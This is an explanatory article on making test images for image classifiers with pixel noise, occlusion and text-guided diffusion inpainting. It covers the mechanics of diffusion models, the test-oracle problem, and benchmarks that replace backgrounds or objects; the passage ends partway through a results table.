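# Diffusion inpainting and semantic occlusion for testing and retraining image classifiers

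## What do noise, occlusion and inpainting do to a test image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled with these classes. They then test it on labelled photographs held back from training, counting how often its output matches the label. Testers can also make new test images from existing photographs by adding random noise to the pixels, covering part of the scene (occlusion), or having a generative model repaint a chosen region to fit a written description (inpainting). Most current inpainting tools are diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

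The ordinary test measures a classifier's accuracy only on images like those it was trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the usual score as the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the classifier and the image x and its label y come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, that means the same places, cameras and photographers' habits.

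Distribution shift is a difference between the images in a classifier's training set and the images it receives in use. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service an image of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". The researchers then measured the effect with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. An Inception-v3 network misclassified 19.06% of animal images from the sites used for training and 41.04% from new sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar at both sets of sites, so the new backgrounds and lighting are the more likely cause of the extra errors.

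Newer models also have this problem. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained an adapted version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on African wildlife photographs. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones, though the species differed as well as the scenery. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, distinguish shifts to wholly new surroundings, such as a hospital that supplied no training data, from milder shifts in which familiar groups appear in new proportions.

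Collecting photographs from every condition in which a classifier might be used is expensive. Altering existing photographs is cheaper, and it lets a tester change one thing while keeping the rest of the scene the same. However, Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes does not necessarily transfer to real shifts.

### Tests and training data

People use altered images both to test classifiers and to train them. An altered image is a useful test when the classifier gets it wrong, because the error points to a weakness. It is useful training data if training on it improves the classifier, regardless of how the classifier did on that image.

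Correct labels matter more in testing than in retraining. A test image with the wrong label produces a false report of a fault, whereas a classifier can usually still learn from a large training set with some wrong labels. An image that every classifier gets right is nearly useless as a test but may do no harm in training. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) remark in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* that earlier surveys of image alteration focused on accuracy gains from training and did not study alteration as a way to automate robustness testing.

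Altered images can be used to test a classifier and then to retrain it, but after retraining they no longer make a fair test. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, compare the process to finding and patching bugs. Altered road scenes expose errors in a driving network, and developers then add those scenes to its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that nobody should train on the corrupted images in their benchmark, which they built to measure how classifiers handle corruptions they were not trained on. In earlier experiments that they review, networks trained on one type of blur did not become reliable on other types, so testing them on the training blur would have overstated how well they handle blur in general.

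### Three operations on one photograph

A single photograph can illustrate noise, occlusion and inpainting. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023) used it in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* to demonstrate GENFUZZER, their tool for testing classifiers. The photograph is labelled "dog" and captioned "a dog sitting in the back seat of a car with sunglasses on". A labelled photograph used as the starting point for alterations is called a seed image.

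The seed image x is a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255. A mask m is a grid of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel that may change and a 0 everywhere else.

Noise needs no mask:

x′ = x + e

Here e holds a separate random number for every colour channel of every pixel. For Gaussian noise, the tester draws these numbers from a bell curve, usually with a mean of zero, and sets the strength of the noise by choosing the standard deviation. Every pixel changes a little, but nothing in the scene moves or disappears. Because the numbers at neighbouring pixels are independent, much of the noise averages out to the eye, and a person sees a grainy picture of the same dog. Real cameras produce similar noise in poor light.

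Occlusion replaces part of the picture with a fill c, for instance a flat grey:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mc

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the image keeps its original pixels where m is 0 and shows only the fill where m is 1. The mask can be a square in a random position. In semantic occlusion, the tester chooses a mask that covers something meaningful, such as the sunglasses, the muzzle or the entire dog. Both kinds of occlusion remove evidence and add none except the outline of the patch.

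Inpainting has almost the same formula:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mg

Occlusion can use the same grey fill for every photograph. In inpainting, the new content g comes from a generator, a model that receives the seed image, the mask and a prompt (the text that describes what to paint) and produces content meant to fit all three. It can match the light inside the car and continue the line of the seat. The generator draws g at random, so the same inputs yield a different picture on each run. One seed image can therefore supply any number of tests, but a failure on one of them may be due to that particular random draw.

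In a made-up example, a pixel on the dog's forehead has a red value of 180, a pixel on the car seat has a red value of 60, and the mask covers the dog. Noise might change these values to 171 and 68, which alters both pixels without erasing either. Occlusion and inpainting overwrite the dog completely and leave the seat unchanged. Grey occlusion sets the forehead pixel to 128, while inpainting white fur might set it to 240.

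The correct label depends on the operation and, for occlusion and inpainting, on where the mask lies.

| Change to the dog photograph | Pixels that change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | all | dog |
| Noise so strong that the animal is no longer visible | all | none |
| Grey patch over the sunglasses | sunglasses | dog |
| Grey patch over the whole animal | dog | none |
| Inpainted beach in place of the car | everything except the dog | dog |
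| Inpainted panda in place of the dog | dog | panda |

Even noise, which looks like the mildest of these operations, preserves an image's class only up to a point, and researchers do not agree on how strong it can be in a test. Hendrycks and Dietterich apply each corruption at five levels of severity and average the results over all five. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the fifth level of the same corruptions because it often hides the object.

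If a patch covers the whole dog, the classifier has no right answer, so it makes no sense to count its output as correct or incorrect. The image can still be informative, because a classifier that outputs "dog" must be relying on the surroundings or on the silhouette of the patch.

Missaoui and colleagues demonstrate an edit that replaces a dog with a panda. Their tool outlines the dog automatically, uses the outline as the mask, and swaps the animal's name in the caption to make the prompt. The correct label for the edited image depends on which classes the classifier has. COCO, one of the photograph collections in their experiments, has ten animal classes, which include "bear" but not "panda". A classifier trained only on those ten cannot output "panda", so its best available answer is "bear". If the classes distinguish dog breeds, repainting the dog as another dog can also change the correct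 label.

### Who says what the right answer is?

When a labelled test photograph is altered, nobody has yet checked whether the label still fits. Software engineers faced this kind of problem long before image classifiers were common. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of supplying such a procedure. A detailed specification would solve this, but nobody has written down what makes a pattern of pixels a dog. A person therefore has to check the images one by one, which soon takes up the time saved by generating them automatically.

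Metamorphic testing is the usual way to test a program without knowing the right answer for any single input. It requires only a rule for how the outputs on two related inputs should compare. *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing* (2008) describes the idea for programs that include machine learning, where a tester changes an input x into x′ so that f(x′) can be predicted from f(x). *DeepEvolution* (2019) illustrates it with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can run a program on both inputs and compare the results without knowing the correct value of either.

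For a classifier, the rule is that a change that preserves the class should also preserve the prediction, or f(x′) = f(x). If the output for the dog photograph is "dog", it should still be "dog" after a little noise is added. Because the seed image has a label y, the tester can also require, more strictly, that f(x′) = y. Hendrycks and Dietterich use both rules. Their "corruption robustness" is the average probability that the output on a corrupted image matches the label, and their "perturbation robustness" is the average probability that it matches the output on the original image. A classifier that returns "cat" for the dog both with and without noise does well on perturbation robustness but badly on corruption robustness.

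The rule passes a classifier that consistently gives the wrong answer "cat", and it raises false alarms whenever the change did not preserve the class. De Silva and colleagues say an alteration must be strong enough that the test is not trivial, but not so strong that it destroys the category, because then a failure would not be evidence about the model.

Tian and colleagues tested networks that output a steering angle. Small differences in steering are harmless, so they allowed the squared error on an altered image to reach a set multiple of the average squared error on the originals. Lowering that multiple catches more real faults but produces more false alarms. The rule fails for large rotations, because turning a road scene by 30 degrees may change the right steering angle, and nobody can say how without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore reported faults only for types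 of alteration where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the originals. This removes many false alarms, but it also excludes any alteration that makes the network fail consistently, since that would raise the average error too.

A classifier may be faulty even when its prediction is correct and unchanged. *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (2022) proposes also checking which parts of the image contributed to the output. If the classifier relied on the dog's head before the image was changed and on the car seat afterward, the check reports a fault even though both outputs are "dog". The check depends on another method to trace an output back to pixels, and that method can be wrong.

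Inpainting a panda over the dog should change the prediction, so this test needs another rule, which takes the expected label from the prompt. This is convenient, but it only shifts the oracle problem to the generator. If the generator paints something that people would not take for a panda, the test counts the generator's error as the classifier's.

### From pixel noise to generative editing

Researchers were shifting, rotating and stretching images by the mid-1990s, at first to obtain more training examples with the same labels. Metamorphic testing, which derives new tests from ones a program has already passed, followed in the late 1990s. *DeepTest*, by Tian and colleagues, combined the two for driving in 2017. It altered road scenes in nine ways, including brightness, rotation, blur, fog and rain, and found thousands of erroneous behaviours in three networks from a public self-driving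 competition. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a common benchmark for classifiers that applies 15 corruptions, at five levels each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. These methods could degrade or tilt a scene but could not replace its contents, for example by putting a different animal in the back seat of a car.

Generative models removed that restriction in stages. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers produced driving scenes in various kinds of weather with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to make images and another to detect the fakes. De Silva and colleagues date practical diffusion models to 2020. The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 made text-guided repainting available to ordinary researchers, and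 a year later Missaoui and colleagues were using it to generate tests. Older methods remain in use, and the review by De Silva and colleagues includes noise and geometric changes alongside diffusion among its ten families, which cover 50 techniques from 2020 to 2025. When they tried the techniques on image search systems, simulated weather and a diffusion method called SaSPA stood out for causing many failures while keeping the images realistic. GAN images were among the least realistic. They tested each technique at only one strength, so the ranking could change at another.

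## How does a text-guided diffusion model fill a masked region?

In the inpainting formula x′ = (1 − m)x + mg, a diffusion model supplies the new content g. The model's main component is a neural network that estimates the noise in a noisy picture so that a program can remove it.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. They then define 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the image values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The variance of the added noise, β_t, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. A single formula gives the noisy image x_t at any step t directly from the clean image x_0:

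x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a grid of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, so it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The red value of 180 in the pixel on the dog's forehead rescales to 0.41, and its contribution fades as follows.

| Step t | Weight on the image | Weight on the noise | What remains of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
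| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

For training, a program picks a photograph, a step t and a noise grid ε at random and mixes them by the formula. The network receives x_t and t and returns an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because the mixing formula can be solved for x_0. At step 1,000, however, that estimate is poor. Almost nothing of the photograph remains, so the best guess is a blurred average of many possible pictures. Sampling therefore goes backwards in small steps:

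x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

with α_t = 1 − β_t. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, σ_t z, except at the last step. The network then makes a new estimate from a slightly cleaner picture.

### Compressing the image

Running a large network hundreds of times on a full-size image is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, instead ran the procedure on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. They first trained an encoder to compress images and a decoder to restore them. Then they trained the noise-estimating network on latents instead of pixels, with the same squared-error loss.

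The encoder in Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model divides an image's height and width by 8 and stores four numbers at each position in the resulting latent, according to Microsoft's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 inpainting*. A 512 by 512 photograph with three colour channels holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Each latent position represents roughly an 8 by 8 block of pixels.

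This design works poorly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of labelled 32 by 32 images that is common in classifier research. Each image shrinks to a latent of 4 by 4 positions. An animal half as wide as the image is only two positions across, so no mask on that grid can follow its outline. A tester could enlarge the image to 512 by 512 first, but each original pixel would become a 16 by 16 block, and the result would look little like the photographs in the model's training set. Shrinking the output back to 32 by 32 would average every 256 generated pixels into one. A model that works directly on small images avoids both problems. Ho and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, but it takes no prompt.

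### Steering with a prompt

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or part of a word. Rombach and colleagues feed these to the noise-estimating network through cross-attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The rows of Q come from positions in the image, K and V come from the text, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. Each image position gets a matching score for every text vector and takes in a mixture of the text vectors weighted by those scores, so a position where an ear is forming can draw more on "panda" than on "car".

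This alone often gives the prompt too little influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

One network can do both because training randomly drops the text from some examples. Much software uses an equivalent form, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) writes with a guidance scale s = 1 + w:

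ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t))

Suppose the estimate at one position is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 1 the program uses 0.30, and at s = 5 it uses 0.70.

Stronger guidance makes the images more typical of the prompt and less varied. Rombach and colleagues measured this on a model that generates ImageNet classes. With s = 1.5, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall (the share of the variety in real images that the generated images cover) fell from 0.62 to 0.48. A tester who raises the guidance scale is therefore likely to get pandas that are easier to recognise but less varied.

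An older technique steers generation with the gradients of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans point out that this resembles an adversarial attack, which adjusts an image to push a classifier towards a chosen answer. Making test images for classifiers this way would be awkward. Their method avoids the problem by using no classifier.

### Keeping the rest of the photograph

Nothing so far ties the generated picture to the car around the dog. One solution leaves the diffusion model as it is and overwrites the known pixels at every step. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, developed this approach. At each step the program takes the seed image x_0, adds the amount of noise that belongs to that step, and combines the result with the model's output. In the notation used here, where m is 1 inside the region to be filled:

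x_{t−1} = (1 − m) · (√ᾱ_{t−1} · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε) + m · x̂_{t−1}

The term x̂_{t−1} is the ordinary sampling step from x_t. The noise levels follow *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies the method to dead regions of a particle detector. The pseudocode in *RePaint* omits the square root on the noise term, so copying it literally adds too little noise.

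If the program only overwrites the known pixels, the filled region fits poorly with the rest of the image. When Lugmayr and colleagues masked part of a dog, the model filled the hole with matching fur that made no sense as part of the animal. The program adds the known pixels without regard to what the model has just generated, then overwrites the model's next correction. Later steps also change the image less, so they cannot repair a bad layout.

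Their remedy is resampling. After a step from x_t to x_{t−1}, the program adds noise to return to x_t and then denoises again:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Some of the generated content survives the added noise, so the next attempt starts from a picture in which the two parts already fit better. The final version uses 250 steps, moves back 10 steps at a time and repeats each stretch 10 times, for roughly 2,500 passes through the network. Repeating steps worked better than adding ordinary steps with the same amount of computation. In a test on 32 ImageNet images, 250 steps with four passes each gave an average perceptual distance from the original of 0.134, against 0.161 for 1,000 ordinary steps.

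People who compared fillings of 100 ImageNet images preferred RePaint to each of three earlier methods for wide and narrow masks. When half the picture was missing, they had no clear preference between RePaint and one of the earlier methods. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues later proved that RePaint has a bias that hampers recovery of the true image, and proposed a correction (*A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, 2023). Their proof covers a simplified linear setting, so it does not show how much the bias matters for photographs.

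The other solution is to train the network for inpainting. *GLIDE* (2021) describes both approaches and reports better results from training. Its developers erased random regions of training images and gave the network the remaining pixels and the mask as extra inputs. Stable Diffusion's first inpainting model does the same with latents. For a 512 by 512 photograph, its network receives three grids:

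- the noisy latent, 64 by 64 by 4
- the encoded photograph with the masked region blanked out, 64 by 64 by 4
- the mask, shrunk to 64 by 64 by 1

The inputs total nine channels, five more than the ordinary model has. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, says the model's developers set the weights for the five new channels to zero before the inpainting training. The network therefore began as an unchanged text-to-image model and gradually learned to use the extra inputs. Training ran for 440,000 steps with artificial masks, a quarter of which covered the entire image. The inpainting version of SDXL, a larger model in the same family, has the same five extra channels and works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

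The trained network receives the clean surroundings at every step, which gives it an advantage at the start of sampling. In RePaint, the known pixels are as noisy as the rest of the image, so the first steps contain almost no information about the car. However, RePaint works with any mask and an existing model without further training. In one side-by-side example from Hugging Face, an ordinary Stable Diffusion model leaves the outline of the mask visible, while the inpainting version gives a cleaner result.

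### Repainting the dog automatically

GENFUZZER, the testing tool by Missaoui and colleagues, gets its mask from a segmentation model, which assigns pixels to objects. Its prompt is the edited caption, "a panda sitting in the back seat of a car with sunglasses on". With a latent inpainting model, the remaining steps are as follows.

1. The encoder compresses the photograph without the dog, and the program fills a latent grid with random numbers.
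2. The network removes noise step by step, using the prompt, the mask and the surroundings.
3. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels, and the program copies the original pixels back outside the mask.

Some edits require changing more than one noun in the caption. *MagicBrush* (2023), a collection of image edits, used ChatGPT to write each new caption from the original caption and an editing instruction. It also used ChatGPT to write shorter local descriptions, because some generators, such as GLIDE, take a prompt that describes only the filled region.

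The tester still has to choose several settings. One is the mask margin, the distance the mask extends beyond the dog's outline. With no margin, a fringe of dog fur may remain around the panda. A wide margin removes the fringe and gives the new animal more room, but the model then repaints more of the seat. Because a latent position is about eight pixels across, a margin of two or three pixels may have little effect. Software can also blur the mask's edge, which Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* recommends for a softer transition.

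Sampling with more steps takes longer and mainly adds detail. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), models trained with 4,000 steps needed only about 100 at sampling time for a near-optimal FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced a sampler that adds no new noise during sampling. From the same starting noise, images made with it in 20 steps often had the same main features as those made in 1,000.

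A random number generator produces that starting noise from a number called the seed. With the same seed, settings and software, a tester can normally recreate an image that a classifier got wrong. Trying other seeds helps show whether the failure depended on that one image.

Some tools also have a setting, often called strength, that controls how much the old content influences the new. Below full strength, sampling starts from a noisy copy of the original region instead of pure noise. Replicate, a company that runs models online, demonstrates this by replacing a white-ish dog with an orange cat. At a strength of 0.8 the cat keeps some of the dog's pale colour, and at 1 it is much more orange. After 800 of 1,000 noising steps on Ho and colleagues' schedule, the original image's weight is only about 0.04, but the average colour of a large region can still survive because independent noise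 cancels out over many pixels.

### Typical faults

Sometimes the generator ignores the prompt and fills the region with more car seat. Training on random masks probably contributes to this. A random mask often covers background that the caption does not mention, so the network can reduce its error by continuing the surroundings without using the text. The fully masked images in Stable Diffusion's training should counteract this, because they have no visible surroundings to continue.

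The old object's outline can also constrain the new one. If the mask fits the dog exactly, the panda has to fit inside the dog's shape, perhaps with a long muzzle or thin legs, and may look like neither animal. A rectangular mask or a wide margin leaves more room for the panda's own shape but replaces more of the original scene.

Shadows, reflections and dents in the seat usually lie outside the segmentation model's outline, so the program preserves them. If the user requests an empty seat, the dog's shadow remains, and the generator may paint a new object that could have cast it. If the user requests a panda, the panda may have a dog's shadow. A classifier could rely on either clue, and a person checking only the animal would miss it.

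Encoding and decoding cause a less visible fault by changing pixels all over the image, even where the mask is 0. Rombach and colleagues measured how well their autoencoders (encoder and decoder pairs) reproduce unedited ImageNet photographs. The one that divides each side by 8 and keeps four channels scored 24.19 decibels on average, or a typical error of about 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The one that divides each side by 4 and keeps three channels scored 27.53 decibels, or an error of about 11. Errors of this size would be obvious if they were independent noise, but they fall mostly on fine texture, where people rarely notice them, though a classifier might still respond to them.

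Copying the original pixels back outside the mask removes this change from the background. PyImageSearch, a programming tutorial site, calls preserving the unmasked area a frequent problem and recommends the same step. However, copying the pixels back can leave a seam, and the filled region still carries the decoder's traces. Control edits can separate the effect of those traces from that of the new content. The edge of the mask is also difficult to handle because one latent position can mix pixels from both sides. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) proposes a way to combine latents that matches combining the pixels themselves.

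### Models in 2025 and 2026

The FLUX models from Black Forest Labs are common successors to Stable Diffusion in recent inpainting research. *A²-Edit* (2026) dates the release of FLUX.1 Fill, a dedicated inpainting model, to 2024, and the releases of FLUX.1 Kontext and the small FLUX.2 klein to 2025. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs that replace the convolutional U-Net of earlier diffusion models with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

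Instruction editors such as Kontext and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 can edit a whole picture from a request like "replace the dog with a panda". They don't need an exact outline, which should reduce the silhouette problem, but they can also change anything in the scene. *Preserving Subject-Clarity in Image Outpainting with Multiscale Wavelet Supervision* (2026), which compares methods for extending pictures beyond their borders, gave GPT-Image-2 a canvas with the missing part in grey, resized its output and then restored the original pixels outside the mask to undo any changes there. Background changes therefore remain a practical concern with a 2026 model.

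Overall realism has improved. *LumosX* (2026), a paper on video generation, compares FLUX with Stable Diffusion 2 for filling in backgrounds. FLUX had the better FID on 2,130 cases, and GPT-4o, a multimodal model, rated it better overall on a random sample of 100. Both measures assess the images as a whole, so they do not show whether stray shadows or distorted outlines have become rarer.

Training a model specifically for inpainting no longer guarantees better fillings. *TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting inpainted forgeries, includes FLUX.1 Fill and two general FLUX.1 models that were not trained for inpainting. On average, the general models produced better fillings, the opposite of the result reported for GLIDE, a much earlier model. One of the general models, FLUX.1 schnell, also needs far fewer steps.

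*InverFill* (2026) provides somewhat more direct evidence about ignored prompts. It presents a method for choosing better starting noise for few-step inpainting. Because the prompts in BrushBench, a standard benchmark, are short and simple, *InverFill* also tests the method on detailed prompts written by a language model. On these prompts, the method improved every generator tested, and for one generator it improved the match between image and text, as measured by CLIP, more than it did on the short prompts. This suggests that few-step generators can follow prompts more closely than they do by default. It is weaker evidence about mistaken labels, because images can match long descriptions better on average even if some still show the wrong animal.

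## What does replacing the background or the object test?

In a photograph of a dog in a car, both the dog and the car seat may lead a classifier to predict "dog". An edit that changes one and keeps the other shows which the classifier depends on. A tester can make four such edits to the photograph.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the background, keep the label | a beach in place of the car | dog | The classifier relies on familiar surroundings |
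| Replace the object, change the label | a panda in place of the dog | panda | If the output is still "dog", the classifier relies on the scene or the old outline |
| Alter one attribute, keep the label | brown fur in place of white | dog | The classifier treats that attribute as part of the class |
| Remove the object | an empty car seat | none | If the output is still "dog", the classifier relies on the scene alone |

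A classifier can also answer wrongly because the edit failed or the generator left traces in the image. A control edit, which repaints a region with the content it already had, helps rule out those traces as the cause.

Removing the object needs a different scoring method because the classifier has to return some class even when the dog is gone and only an empty seat remains. A single output of "dog" therefore proves little. The tester instead counts how often the classifier still returns the original label across many photographs and compares that rate with the rate expected from guessing. GENFUZZER's swap of a dog for a panda belongs in the second row, but most published benchmarks replace the background because the original label then stays valid.

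### Backgrounds before generative models

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and kept 450 test photographs of each, a collection called ImageNet-9. They then cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. The background came from the same class in one version, such as a bird on another bird's branch, and from a random class in a second.

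The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after two kinds of training.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet-trained network loses 20 points of accuracy between the first row and the third, but it loses 14 of those points even when the new background comes from the same class. Rough edges and mismatched lighting or scale probably explain much of that 14-point loss. Only the remaining 6 points measure the effect of the background's class. Across all the networks, this gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether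 finer classes or more training data explained the difference, but neither fully explained it.

Accuracy on the background-only images was 43.6%, compared with 11% for guessing, so scenes carry a lot of information about the label. To make these images, the researchers covered the object's bounding box with a strip copied from elsewhere in the photograph. They avoided learned inpainting because a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The rectangle was still visible and revealed the object's size. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on the background-only images, so size may explain part of the 43.6%.

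For about 35% of the test photographs, a network trained on ImageNet-9 classified the full picture correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. This figure includes errors caused by cutting and pasting the object, so it probably overstates how often the network depended on the background.

Adding noise to only the object or only the background is a rougher version of the same test. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) reports that noise on the object lowers accuracy more on average than noise on the background, but that some highly accurate models lost much more accuracy from background noise.

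### Counting the predictions that flip

Average accuracy doesn't show how a classifier's predictions change for individual objects. Suppose a tester shows a classifier 1,000 objects on their original backgrounds and again on new ones.

| | Correct on the new background | Wrong on the new background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original | 840 | 80 |
| Wrong on the original | 30 | 50 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 87% because 80 predictions change from right to wrong and only 30 change from wrong to right. If 55 had changed in each direction, accuracy would have stayed the same, even though the background would have affected just as many predictions.

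With b flips from right to wrong, c flips from wrong to right and n objects, the drop and its standard error are:

drop = (b − c)/n = 0.05

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.010

The 95% interval is therefore about 3 to 7 points. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 photographs with the same accuracies would give a wider interval of about 2.3 to 7.7 points. Pairing is more precise because differences in difficulty between objects largely cancel out. If each object appears on several new backgrounds, the results for that object are related, so the tester should treat the object, not the image, as the unit.

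The same table is useful for a control edit. Suppose repainting the original backgrounds makes 25 correct predictions wrong and 20 wrong predictions right. The net drop in accuracy is only half a point, so most of the 5-point drop comes from the new content.

Choosing seed images by how the classifier performed on them distorts this comparison. If the tester had kept only the 920 photographs that the classifier originally got right, no prediction could flip from wrong to right. The same control edit would then appear to lower accuracy by 25/920, or 2.7 percentage points. A benchmark built from photographs that classifiers already recognise will therefore show some drop after almost any change.

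### Painting new backgrounds

Diffusion models can blend an object into its new surroundings, which reduces the rough edges seen in ImageNet-9 images. For *ImageNet-E* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues made 11 versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs, or 47,872 images in 373 classes. They took the masks from ImageNet-S, a set of hand-checked object outlines. For background edits, their program works much like RePaint but starts from a noisy copy of the photograph, so some of the original scene can survive.

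Their program changes how cluttered the background is. It measures clutter by splitting the image x into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform F and adding up their amplitudes A:

L = Σ |A(F(x))|

Fine-grained, busy texture raises L. At each step, the program adjusts the background slightly to raise or lower L. The first half of the main comparison gives the average drops for seven networks.

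| Edit | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no other change (control) | 1.3 |
| Simpler background | 6.2 |
| More complex background | 9.2 |
| Random background | 11.9 |
| Background optimised to cause errors | 27.9 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | 18.3 |

The control suggests that the diffusion process itself does little harm. The result for simpler backgrounds is harder to explain, because an animal should stand out better against a plain scene. The networks may have relied on familiar settings that the simpler backgrounds removed, or the nudging may have left traces that are absent from the control images.

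Shrinking the animal lowered accuracy by an average of 18.3 points, more than any ordinary background edit. Moving the shrunken animal to a random position added only about 4 points, bringing the average drop to 22.6. Newer and larger networks generally lost less. With the more complex background, for example, ResNet-50 lost 13.4 points and ConvNeXt-B, a later convolutional network, lost 4.9.

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, constrained the generator less. They masked everything except the object and repainted the background with Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model, using 20 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They started with about 30,000 ImageNet photographs that a group of seven classifiers usually classified correctly. Removing those with unclear objects or poor masks left 5,505 photographs in 582 classes. Their main comparison uses 1,000 of these,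 two from each of 500 classes.

The prompts contained the class name alone, an automatic caption of the original photograph, or a request for a coloured or textured background. The table gives average accuracy for the seven original classifiers, seven versions of CLIP and seven of EVA-CLIP, a later family with a more stable training method.

| Background | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
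|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Class name as prompt | 94.7% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Original caption as prompt | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Colour | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Texture | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Optimised to cause errors | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The drops in the first column are probably too large, because the same seven classifiers helped to select the photographs. But selection cannot explain all of the loss, since CLIP was not used to select them and still lost 5.9 points with the caption prompt, which asks for a scene similar to the original.

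The colour and texture rows call for more caution because Malik and colleagues tried several wordings of each and report the one with the lowest accuracy. A plain red backdrop or a "distorted" texture is also an unusual setting for most objects, so these rows are closer to stress tests than to tests of everyday use.

CLIP improved by 4.2 points when the prompt contained only the class name. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because a CLIP text encoder steers the generator. The generator may also have painted typical surroundings for the class, which would make the object easier to identify.

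### Changing one attribute

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used captions to change one thing at a time in a photograph. One model captioned each photograph, and a language model then altered the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as "photo" to "sculpture". A filter rejected edits too close in meaning to the class name. Stable Diffusion then redrew the whole picture from the new caption, reusing parts of its processing of the original to preserve the layout.

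The seed images were 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes that networks often recognise by context. The edited set contained fewer than 800 images. The control set contained a version of each photograph regenerated from its unchanged caption.

| Classifier | Original | Redrawn (control) | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
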